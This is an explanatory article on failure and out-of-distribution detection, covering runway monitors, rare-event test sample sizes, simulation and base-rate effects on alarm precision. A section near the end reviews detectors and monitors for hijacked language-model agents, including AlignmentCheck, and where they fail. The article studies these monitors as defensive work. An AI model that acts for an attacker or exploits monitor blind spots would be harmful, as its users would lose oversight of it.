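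*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several other studies in which methods designed for OOD detection did worse at detecting failures. However, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes a benchmark of medical images under distribution shift in which no single score, including softmax probability, was best in every setting.

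### Three kinds of monitor on a runway detector

An engineer could also use several detectors, each watching for a different problem. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort detectors, which they call monitors, into three categories:

- An *ODD monitor* checks whether the system is operating within its written limits, often using other sensors.
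- An *OOD monitor* looks only at the input and compares it with the training data.
- An *OMS monitor* looks at the model's internal features or outputs for signs of an error.

Under this scheme, maximum softmax probability, energy and Mahalanobis distance are all OMS monitors, although most researchers call them OOD detectors. Dario and colleagues classify them this way because an odd feature value may come from an unusual input or from the model processing an ordinary one incorrectly, and the value alone isn't enough to tell which.

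The scheme was tested on a model that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The training data were synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio. Only 7,868 of the original 12,212 images were inside the operational design domain (ODD), so the rest were discarded. The model, a small object detector called YOLOv5-n, was trained on 6,410 images of 22 runways and validated on images of five others.

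The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against the limits for a normal landing approach. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and number of edges, and flagged extreme values. The OMS monitor drew boxes around the model's internal values for correct detections only, as Guérin and colleagues recommend.

The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. An image counted as an error if the model missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. Dario and colleagues measured three quantities as shares of all images: errors that a monitor flags (*safety gain*), errors that it lets through (*residual hazard*) and correct results that it flags (*availability cost*). The last column below is calculated from their figures:

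| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| ODD + OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| OOD + OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

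Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, about twice as many as any one of them alone. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the three kinds complement one another, but the combination flagged 41% of all images. Flagging 41% at random would have caught 41% of the errors, for a safety gain of about 8.2%, compared with the actual 9.7%. Random flagging would have an error precision of 20%. The ODD and OOD monitors were each barely better than that, and only the OMS monitor was clearly better.

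A second test used copies of the images with five kinds of damage at three levels of severity. The OOD monitor caught far more errors here, partly because it flagged so many images. With the mildest Gaussian noise, the model made errors on 31.9% of images, and the OOD monitor caught all of them. But it also flagged another 67.9% of images, on which the model was correct. The OMS monitor caught errors on only 3.9% of images. With medium "frosted" blur, the OOD monitor did worse than random flagging, because the model was wrong on 31% of the images the monitor flagged, compared with 39% of all the images.

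Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for damaged images because such damage is relatively rare. They also conclude that the monitors still reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

### Labels, lucky guesses and retrained models

Testing for errors requires the correct answer for each input. Dario and colleagues call the model scope "purely theoretical" because nobody knows the correct answer for every possible input. Guérin and colleagues reply that a tester needs answers only for the test inputs, and existing datasets have labels.

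That is a good reply when the labels are right, but when they are wrong, a correct prediction can still be counted as an error, as with the classifier that recognised the oranges behind the flying fox. Severe damage to an image also makes the correct label doubtful, as in the heavily brightened photograph of a dog. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a change in appearance can leave the classification task ill-posed even though the classes are the same. It recommends treating such inputs as OOD and discarding the predictions.

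Under model scope, a lucky guess also counts as safe. Suppose a camera fault turns every image white, and the tester keeps the original labels. A classifier that answers "dog" for every white image is right whenever a dog was in front of the camera. If there are ten equally common classes and a detector flags every image, one in ten of its flags would count as a false alarm.

Averly and Chao's defence is that rejecting correct answers makes a classifier less useful. This is persuasive when the model can recognise the object, as with a slightly blurred dog, but less so when it is right by accident or working outside its approved conditions. In the runway test, the availability lost to the ODD monitor came from images that were outside the landing limits but on which the model was correct. Engineers may want the system to reject those images anyway, because they have not approved it for such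 conditions. The survey by Yang and colleagues allows for this by defining OOD inputs as those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize", whereas model scope covers only those to which it cannot.

The inputs a model can handle also change with each new version. Averly and Chao compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a CLIP model on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other unusual depictions of known classes. The ResNet-50 classified 36% of the images correctly and CLIP 61%. With maximum softmax probability as the detector, the ResNet-50 system accepted 72% of the images and the CLIP system 92%. A test that labelled all the images OOD would therefore make the CLIP system look worse, although CLIP classified many more of them correctly.

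Averly and Chao see this as a reason to make the labels depend on the model. Updating the labels also takes little work, since the tester can keep the same images and correct answers and run the new model on them. Comparing detectors across models is harder. Suppose one model makes 100 errors on 1,000 images and its detector catches 80, while a better model makes 40 errors and its detector catches 24. The second detector has lower error recall, 60% against 80%, but its system lets through 16 errors instead of 20.

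Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, which reflects both the classifier's accuracy and how well the detector ranks its errors. AURC is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all the shares of inputs that the system might accept, so lower is better. They used it to compare ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict errors, with a softmax baseline that averages 50 randomised runs of the classifier. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet was better at ranking its own classifier's errors, but the baseline's classifier was more accurate, and the baseline had the lower AURC, 0.067 compared with 0.073.

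Some developers want to find new classes regardless of what the model predicts. Yang and colleagues, in their ImageNet-OOD work, give the example of systems that collect unfamiliar objects in order to learn about them. A test based on model errors doesn't show whether a detector can tell a new object from a familiar one that the model misclassified.

### Choosing the test population

For a system that only needs to stop wrong answers, the proposal solves much of the labelling problem. Once the tester has a model and a correct answer for an input, they don't have to decide how bright is too bright or which coordinates to use for a density. But they still have to choose the inputs. Guérin and colleagues recommend including OOD inputs in tests of error detection, which they say researchers rarely do. A tester who follows this advice must decide which OOD inputs to include and how many.

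The effect of that choice can be calculated for the perfect OOD detector. Let $\alpha$ be the share of test inputs that are OOD, and let $e_{\text{in}}$ and $e_{\text{out}}$ be the model's error rates on ID and OOD inputs. Its error recall is

$$\frac{\alpha\, e_{\text{out}}}{\alpha\, e_{\text{out}} + (1-\alpha)\, e_{\text{in}}}$$

The model gets every input from a new class wrong, so $e_{\text{out}} = 1$. If it also gets 6.3% of ID inputs wrong, as the ResNet-34 did, a perfect OOD detector has an error recall of 94% when half of the inputs are OOD, 64% when a tenth are, and 14% when one in a hundred is. The median below 0.93 in Guérin and colleagues' experiment therefore depends on the sizes of their datasets as well as the accuracy of their networks. In operation, where OOD inputs may be rare, a perfect OOD detector could miss most of the model's errors.

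The choice of inputs also affects which detector looks best. Jaeger and colleagues compared maximum softmax probability with Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer trained to recognise broad categories from CIFAR-100. Softmax had the better (lower) AURC, 0.070 against 0.158, when they tested the model on kinds of object that belonged to those categories but were left out of training. Mahalanobis distance was better, 0.222 against 0.255, in a separate test of a CIFAR-100 classifier on new classes from Tiny ImageNet.

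One response is to accept an answer only if the input passes both an OOD threshold and a confidence threshold, as Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) do in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. In their main tests, adding an OOD score to maximum softmax probability helped noticeably with far-OOD inputs but hardly at all with near-OOD ones. These comparisons used the best pair of thresholds for each test set, so adding a second score could not make the result worse.

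They also ran a more realistic test, in which they chose the thresholds for a CIFAR-100 classifier using CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, then tested it with handwritten digits as the OOD data instead. They measured success with F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of ID inputs that the system both accepts and classifies correctly. Using two scores together gave an F1 of 26.0%, compared with 24.4% and 24.9% for the individual scores. Choosing the thresholds using the digits would have raised the F1 for the two scores to 31.9%. Not knowing which OOD inputs would arrive therefore lowered F1 by more than adding a second score raised it.

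## How many rare events a test needs

Suppose a developer has decided which inputs count as OOD and can collect them at random while the system is running. Each encounter with such an input is an OOD event. The detector has caught every event so far, and the developer wants to claim that it catches at least a fraction $r$ of all OOD events.

If the true detection rate were exactly $r$, the chance of catching $n$ independent events in a row would be $r^n$, and a worse detector would have a smaller chance. The developer can claim a rate of at least $r$ with 95% confidence once that chance is no more than 5%:

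$$r^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln r}$$

For a detection rate of 99%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the test needs 299 events. As a rule of thumb, $n$ is about 3 divided by the miss rate the developer will allow.

A single miss raises the number considerably. The developer then has to include the chance of exactly one miss, so the condition becomes $r^n + n\,r^{n-1}(1-r) \le 0.05$. The table gives the events needed for 95% confidence:

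| Detection rate to show | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The 95% confidence level describes the test. A detector that catches fewer than 99% of events has at most a 5% chance of catching all 299. This does not mean that a detector that catches all 299 has a 95% chance of being one that catches at least 99% of events.

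The test is also hard for good detectors to pass. A detector with a true detection rate of 99.5% misses half as many events on average as one with a rate of 99%, but it has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 events. Using 473 events and allowing up to one miss raises its chance of passing to 32%.

The developer has to make that choice before starting. If the developer plans for 299 events, sees one miss and then carries on to 473, a poor detector has two chances to pass. A detector that catches exactly 99% of events would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the developer changes the detector to fix the miss, the count starts again, because the earlier events tested a different detector.

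### From events to miles

If a fleet of vehicles meets one OOD event per million miles, it has to drive about 299 million miles to collect 299 events, and about 3 billion to collect 2,995. Someone also has to find the events without relying on the detector, because reviewing only the inputs it flags would never reveal the events it missed. When events are this rare, most of the flagged inputs may also be false alarms.

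*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to fatal crashes, treating each mile as a trial and each death as a failure. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred vehicles 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles to collect.

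Those fleet sizes are now out of date. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its own data. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) gives the company's end-of-March figure as more than 220 million. Waymo therefore drove about 50 million miles in three months, and at that pace it would have passed 299 million by the end of September.

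This is enough to measure some outcomes well. The June data, which Waymo published in September 2026, imply about three crashes with serious injury or death, while the benchmark for human drivers in the same areas predicts about 58. Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone.

However, crash statistics don't give a detector's miss rate. A mile without a crash may have contained no OOD event, or one that the detector missed but that didn't lead to a crash.

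It is also debatable whether all these miles belong in one total. Waymo combines miles from successive software releases because dividing them would weaken the comparison, and notes that researchers often do the same with other safety technology. In a mailing-list post in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, lists every software update as something that may invalidate earlier experience. Combining releases seems reasonable for judging whether the service has reduced crashes so far. It is much harder to justify for a detector that scores a network's features, because retraining the network changes the scores.

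### Counting kinds instead of pictures

The formula assumes independent events, but pictures of the same strange object are not independent. Suppose a detector catches every picture of 90% of the kinds of object it might be shown, and no pictures of the other 10%. If the tester picks one kind at random and collects 1,000 pictures of it, the detector has a 90% chance of a perfect record, and the formula would then wrongly support a detection rate of 99.7%. If the tester instead collects one picture of each of 29 random kinds, the chance of a perfect record is only 4.7%, so the smaller test is more likely to expose the detector's failures.

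*How Many Categories Are Enough?* (Thai and Nguyen, 2026) works out what this means for industrial inspection, looking at false alarms rather than misses. A factory has normal images of several categories of product and wants an alarm threshold that will also work for a category it hasn't yet seen. For each known category, the loss is the share of normal images that the detector flags. Thai and Nguyen prove that, even if the detector raises no false alarms in any known category, certifying an average loss of at most 0.20 with 95% confidence takes at least 14 categories. Certifying a loss of at most 0.10 takes at least 29, and 0.05 takes at least 59.

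The proof uses the same reasoning as the zero-miss rule, with categories as the events. If a share $q$ of all categories have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, the average loss is $q$, but $n$ random categories will all show zero loss with probability $(1-q)^n$. While that probability is above 5%, a rule that must work for any distribution of losses can't certify an average below $q$.

These numbers are minimums. The certification method that Thai and Nguyen used needs at least 60, 240 or 958 categories for the same three levels. Their datasets had between 11 and 15 categories for setting a threshold, and other steps of the method left only three or four of those for certification. With so few, the method failed to certify a usable threshold in any of 960 configurations.

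They then counted the same data in images, treating each image as independent. This gave them 72 to 191 units instead of three or four, and they obtained a usable threshold in 37% to 60% of cases, depending on the datasets. But that certificate covers only further images from the same mix of products, so it can't show what will happen with a new product.

The proof works for any loss between 0 and 1, so it also applies to miss rates. To show that the average miss rate across kinds of OOD input is at most 5%, a developer needs at least 59 kinds, unless they assume something about how miss rates vary. The ImageNet test set NINCO has 64 classes, just above this minimum. The best detector's average miss rate on them is 27.5%. If they were a random sample of all classes outside ImageNet, Hoeffding's inequality, the general bound behind Thai and Nguyen's method, would give an upper limit of about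 43% on the detector's average miss rate across all those classes. But NINCO's makers didn't pick the classes at random, so even that limit isn't guaranteed.

### A few common surprises or many rare ones

How much a developer learns from meeting surprises depends on how many kinds there are. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two imaginary worlds in which a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles. One has a short list of 100 kinds of surprise, and the other has a long list of 100,000. The developers drive a billion test miles and fix every problem they find:

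| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Surprises in a billion miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average encounters with each kind | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of kinds seen | Over 99.99% | About 1% |
| Surprises after the fixes | Almost none | One per 1.01 million miles |

With the long list, the vehicle is almost as unsafe after a billion miles of testing and about a thousand repairs as it was before. It would take 69 billion miles to encounter even half the kinds of event on the list.

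Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when so much of its probability is in rare kinds of events. Koopman applied the term to real roads on a 2018 slide but put a question mark after it, so this was then a conjecture. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* is more definite and argues that there are too many rare situations to catch them all. Some are new combinations of familiar things. A pedestrian may rest a hand on a fixed stop sign, or a construction worker may hold up a portable one. A vehicle should stop for both, but at the portable sign it has to wait until the worker turns the sign round.

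A long list of rare events is a good reason to want a detector. In the abstract of *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman concludes that vehicles need a way to detect surprises, since developers can't prepare for each one.

For testing the detector, the length of the list matters less than how the developers use the events. If they test a finished detector on rare events as they occur, a perfect record on 299 random events supports a 99% detection rate with either list. The sample doesn't have to include every kind of event, just as a poll doesn't have to include every voter. But if the developers save the events and tune later versions on them, a perfect score on the saved events covers only kinds the developers already know. With the long list, 99% of the next rare events will be of other kinds.

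### Estimating how much is still unseen

Developers don't know which list they face, but the events they have recorded contain a clue. I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the probability that the next event will be of a kind nobody has yet recorded. In the form that *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives, the estimate is

$$\hat{M} = \frac{N_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of events and $N_1$ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once.

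Suppose a fleet has recorded 20 strange events: seven loose animals, five pieces of furniture on the road, three floods, two fallen signs, a parade float, a swarm of bees and a landing hot-air balloon. Three of these kinds occurred only once, so the estimated probability that the next event will be of a new kind is 3/20, or 15%.

To see why this works, we can remove one event at random. Its kind will be missing from the other 19 only if it is the float, the bees or the balloon. Each of those three would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 19 events.

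The estimate differs greatly between Koopman's two worlds. After a billion miles with the short list, almost no kind of event will have occurred exactly once, so the estimate will be close to zero. With the long list, about 990 of the 1,000 events will be the only one of their kind, so the estimate will be about 99%.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to kinds that a system has encountered too rarely to handle reliably. From the list of 20 events, we can estimate the chance that the next event is of a kind recorded at most once. By the same removal argument, we count the three single events and both fallen signs, because removing either sign leaves only one. The estimate is 5/20, or 25%.

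One of the method's limits is that it is imprecise with few events. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the method's worst-case mean squared error is between 0.608/$n$ and 0.618/$n$. That is a typical error of about 8 percentage points with 100 events and more than 17 points with 20, so the 15% above is little more than a guess.

More data doesn't always solve the problem. The probability of meeting a new kind shrinks as the record grows, and a developer may care whether it is one in a thousand or one in ten thousand. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that the ratio of the estimate to the true probability isn't guaranteed to approach one unless the distribution of kinds meets certain conditions.

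The estimate also depends on how people sort events into kinds. If the fleet's engineers put the float, the bees and the balloon into one category called "unusual obstacles", no kind occurs exactly once and the estimate falls from 15% to zero. The events must also come from the conditions in which the system will operate, so a record from Phoenix is a poor guide to new kinds of event in a city with snow. Even a good estimate gives only the chance of meeting something new, not the chance that the detector will catch it.

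### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that discussions of the long tail put too much weight on the shape of the distribution. In their view, the main problem is that safety-critical events are rare and depend on many variables, such as weather, road layout and the behaviour of everyone nearby, so most data contain almost no information about them.

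They make this precise for training. A network learns by averaging many examples' suggestions for how to adjust its parameters, an average called the gradient. Let $p_B$ be the probability that an example is safety-critical. Liu and Feng assume that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average, and that an example's contribution is typically the same size whether or not it is critical. They compare the usual average with one that sets the contribution of every ordinary example to zero. Both are correct on average, but their variances satisfy

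$$\text{Var}(\text{all examples}) \ge \frac{1}{p_B}\,\text{Var}(\text{critical examples only})$$

If one example in a million is critical, the usual average has at least a million times the variance. This bound is proportional to $1/p_B$, where $p_B$ is the probability that an example is critical. Liu and Feng describe the growth as exponential because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, where one in a million counts as 6.

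Training only on the critical examples, as the inequality suggests, requires someone to identify them first. Liu and Feng acknowledge that this is hard, and identifying unusual inputs is the whole task of an OOD detector.

The miles of testing needed follow the same proportion, since collecting 299 events takes $299/p$ miles when the chance of an event is $p$ per mile. A better detector makes fewer misses, so showing that it catches 99.9% of events takes ten times as many events as showing that it catches 99%. Liu and Feng are right that the shape of the distribution doesn't affect this arithmetic, but it does matter to developers who hope to find surprises and fix them one at a time, as Koopman's two lists show.

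### Using evidence from before the test

The zero-miss rule doesn't use anything the developer knew before the test. With Bayesian statistics, the developer can include this knowledge by first stating how probable different failure rates seem. These probabilities are called the prior, and the developer then updates them with the test results.

When a test produces few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on the prior, so an optimistic one could be dangerous. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, reduce this risk by asking for only a limited statement. The developer gives a probability $\theta$ that the system already meets an ambitious engineering goal, a failure rate of at most $\varepsilon$. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior that fits the statement. With no failures, the number of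 miles needed for 95% confidence in a less demanding failure rate $p$ is approximately

$$n = \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(19 \cdot \frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

The 19 comes from odds of 95 to 5. Zhao and colleagues set $p$ to the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, and $\varepsilon$ to one hundredth of it. A developer who is 90% sure they have reached the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under the zero-miss rule. A developer who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

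The same method works for a detector. If the developer wants to show a miss rate of at most 1% and the engineering goal is 0.01%, the test needs about 75 events with $\theta = 0.9$ and about 520 with $\theta = 0.1$. The zero-miss rule requires 299 events.

The saving is real if the prior is justified. But with $\theta = 0.9$, the test only has to raise the developer's confidence from 90% to 95%, so most of that confidence depends on the evidence for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by established methods. A learned OOD detector has no comparable proof, so its developer would probably have to rely on tests with altered or synthetic inputs and argue separately that the results hold for real events. With this prior, there is also no amount of testing that can support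 a claim stricter than $\varepsilon$.

### Making rare events common in simulation

A simulator can produce rare events as often as the tester likes. This changes how often failures occur, so the tester has to correct for it, and the standard method is importance sampling. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scene $x$ in real operation, $g(x)$ its probability in the simulator, and $m(x)$ equal to 1 if the detector misses it and 0 otherwise. The tester runs $n$ simulated scenes and calculates

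$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

The ratio $p/g$ gives less weight to scenes that the simulator produces too often. On average, the result equals the real rate of misses, provided the simulator can produce every scene the detector might miss.

Suppose each simulated run covers one mile, and the tester wants to study a child stepping out from behind a lorry in fog. The tester believes this happens once per million miles and makes the simulator produce it in half of all runs. Each run containing the scene then gets a weight of $10^{-6}/0.5$, or two in a million. If 1,000 of 2,000 runs contain the scene and the detector misses 100 of them, the estimate is one miss per ten million miles. Collecting 1,000 such scenes on real roads would take about a billion miles.

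The estimate is accurate only if the figure of one in a million is. If the scene really happens once per 100,000 miles, the true rate of misses is ten times higher than the estimate, and the 2,000 runs would not reveal the mistake. The tester needs a probability model of the rare events but has little data to build one, because the events are so rare. A kind of event that nobody thought to include gets no runs, so it adds nothing to the estimate.

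In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues estimated the probability of an accident in a highway scenario, given a base distribution that describes ordinary traffic. They used a version of importance sampling that adapts $g$ as the runs proceed, which was 2 to 20 times faster than drawing scenes directly from the base distribution. This speedup is useful, but they also estimated that validating safety claims would take billions of miles of real driving.

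Gains are harder to achieve in complicated scenes. In an earlier version of their paper, Liu and Feng (2022) note that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables. If a scene's variables are independent, its weight is the product of their weights. If each variable's weight averages 1 and its square averages 1.1, the squared weight of a scene with 100 variables averages about 13,800. A few runs with enormous weights can then determine the result. Liu and Feng say this is why most such methods handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

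Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, describe a developer who simulates 10 billion miles using data from 100 million miles of real roads. If a kind of event happens once per 100 million miles on average, there is a 37% chance that the road data contain no examples of it. Koopman and Wagner point out that many such kinds of events, taken together, may occur far more often than once per 100 million miles. Simulating more miles from the same data would not add the missing kinds.

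## Why most alarms are false when the events are rare

When OOD events are rare, misses take a long time to count, and most of a detector's alarms may be false. The second effect is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain a much larger share of OOD inputs than most systems would meet in operation. Zhang and colleagues used 45,000 ID images and 54,879 OOD images in their near-OOD test for ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues used one OOD input for every five ID inputs in their outlier exposure experiments. On a road or a production line, the share might be one in a thousand or one in a million.

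AUROC does not reflect how rare OOD inputs are. It measures how often a detector ranks a random OOD input above a random ID input, so adding a million more ID inputs from the same source leaves it essentially unchanged. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, contrasts it with AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against detection rate, which does depend on the proportion of OOD inputs. But if half of the test inputs are OOD, AUPRC measures how well the detector would work in a system where half of all inputs are OOD, rather than one where they are rare.

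### From prevalence to precision

Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, or share of inputs in operation that are OOD. Let $d$ be the detection rate, which is one minus the miss rate, and $f$ the false alarm rate. Out of $N$ inputs, the detector correctly flags $\pi d N$ on average and wrongly flags $(1-\pi) f N$. Precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are OOD, is therefore

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

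Suppose one input in 10,000 is OOD, and the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs and flags 5% of ID inputs. It then raises an average of 0.95 true alarms and 499.95 false ones per 10,000 inputs. That is about 526 false alarms for each true one, or a precision of 0.19%. Catching every OOD input would barely help, because there would still be about 500 false alarms for each true one.

For half of the alarms to be true, the two terms in the denominator must be equal:

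$$f = \frac{\pi d}{1-\pi} = \frac{0.95}{9{,}999} \approx 0.000095$$

The detector could then flag only about one ID input in 10,500. The table gives the precision at other false alarm rates and prevalences, always with 95% detection:

| Prevalence | 5% false alarms | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 49% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 8.7% | 49% | 90% |
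| 1 in 10,000 | 0.19% | 0.94% | 8.7% | 49% |

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this formula to software that detects break-ins to computer networks. In the example, a small site logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if the software detected every intrusion, a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 would mean that only two thirds of the alarms were true. Axelsson expected security staff to learn to ignore the alarms if precision was low. There is some evidence of this in medicine. Umsonst, Ruths and Sandberg (2021), in *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation*, cite a survey of 460 anaesthetists who had deliberately switched off an alarm; 68% of them gave too many false alarms as a reason.

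Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, checked the formula on real data. Their detector looked for sudden moves in the price of US stock-index futures in order to find the dates of economic announcements. They ran it on three lists of candidate dates:

| Share of candidates that were real | Measured precision |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 82% | 91% |
| 10.5% | 18.3% |

The formula predicted a precision of 17.7% on the third list, whereas averaging the precision on the first two lists would have given 95.5%. The detector's false alarm rate was about 36%, but no one could have measured it from the first list, which contained no false candidates.

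Prevalence matters less for comparing detectors. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, estimates that 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be false if 2% of citations were faulty. It adds that the ranking of tools stays the same at any prevalence. This is true of a ranking by precision, because it depends only on the ratio $d/f$, but a ranking by total harm can change. Suppose a miss does as much harm as 100 false alarms. One detector catches 95% of OOD inputs with 5% false alarms, and another catches 60% with 0.1%. If half of the inputs are OOD, the first detector's errors do about an eighth as much harm as the second's. If one in 10,000 is OOD, the second's errors do about a tenth as much harm as the first's.

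Low precision may also be acceptable when an alarm only triggers a second check that takes little effort. If the detectors' errors were independent, adding a second detector with the same error rates would raise precision in the main example from 0.19% to 3.5%, and adding a third would raise it to 41%. Detectors that use the same features tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would probably be smaller. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests checking only high-value decisions, such as large money transfers, where attacks may be a larger share of the cases.

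### Detectors of hijacked language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out tasks by using tools such as mail clients and payment services. If an attacker hijacks it, the agent works towards the attacker's goal instead of its user's. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of software that looks for signs of hijacking in records of an agent's actions. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied the share.

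Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests, mainly on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic records covering email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. They set each threshold to flag 80% of the attacked sessions in the training data. Most of their detectors learned from examples of attacks, which OOD detectors usually don't have, but the precision formula is the same. These are the results for three of them, with precision calculated for a prevalence of 2%:

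| What the detector uses | AUROC | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as the number of steps | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 0.054 |
| Behaviour and tool names | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.076 |
| Behaviour and the order of tool calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.238 |

The second detector would raise 12.2 false alarms for each true one. In the test set, which had 831 attacked and 825 harmless sessions, about 80% of its alarms were true. If one session in a thousand were attacked, 0.4% of its alarms would be true.

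Precision also depends on the choice of harmless sessions. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless examples that are difficult to tell from attacks. With prevalence still at 2%, its precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if they were all hard negatives. A precision figure therefore means little unless the tester says which normal inputs were used to calculate it.

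**Unseen tools.** Abbasi and colleagues also tested the detectors with some or all of the tool names hidden. With every name hidden, the second detector's false alarm rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7% and the third's from 4.5% to 73.7%. The ranking by AUROC reversed, with the behaviour-only detector first at 0.830 and the third detector last at 0.674. No training session had contained an unknown tool, so these sessions were themselves out of distribution for the detectors. Hiding some tool names during training largely solved the problem for the third detector, keeping its false alarm rate between 5% and 7%.

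Abbasi and colleagues also tested the detectors on a second benchmark, AgentDojo, which has recordings of real models at work. Every detector trained on AgentDrift had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, which is no better than chance. The same designs reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo, so AgentDojo did contain differences they could learn.

AlignmentCheck, a monitor trained on neither benchmark, asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request. With Llama 3.3 70B, it had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo, but its standard decision rule flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions. At 2% prevalence, this gives a precision of 0.096, meaning that fewer than one in ten alarms would be correct. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, its precision was 0.320 on AgentDojo and 0.054 on AgentDrift. The 0.320 estimate is uncertain (95% interval 0.20 to 0.59), partly because there were only 392 harmless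 AgentDojo sessions.

### Setting the false alarm rate from normal data

Developers can measure false alarms much more easily than misses because they usually have plenty of normal inputs. In *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, Deng (2026) calculates how many normal inputs they need.

The simplest method is to score $m$ normal images and use the highest score as the threshold. This keeps the false alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ if at least one of the $m$ images is among the highest-scoring fraction $\alpha$ of all normal images. The chance that none of them is in that fraction is $(1-\alpha)^m$, which has the same form as the chance of catching every OOD event in a test. The sample sizes needed for 95% confidence are therefore the same, at least 299 normal images for a 1% claim and 2,995 for a 0.1% claim. With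 150 images, the lowest rate a developer can claim is 1.98%.

In the example with one OOD input in 10,000, half of the alarms will be true only if the false alarm rate is about 0.0095%. Showing that a detector meets this rate takes about 31,500 normal inputs, whereas collecting 299 OOD events would take about three million inputs. A camera that records ten frames a second produces 31,500 frames in under an hour. However, the calculation requires independent samples, and consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. Deng makes a similar point about factory images from the same batch. On average, 31,500 inputs collected this way would also include about three OOD ones. If nobody removes them, they could raise the threshold and cause more misses.

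A threshold can also be higher than necessary, so Umsonst and colleagues look for a false alarm rate that is close to the target, not merely below it. By one of their formulas, 4,239 normal samples are enough to bring the rate within one percentage point of 5% with 95% confidence. As few as 59 can be enough to show only that the rate is at most 5%.

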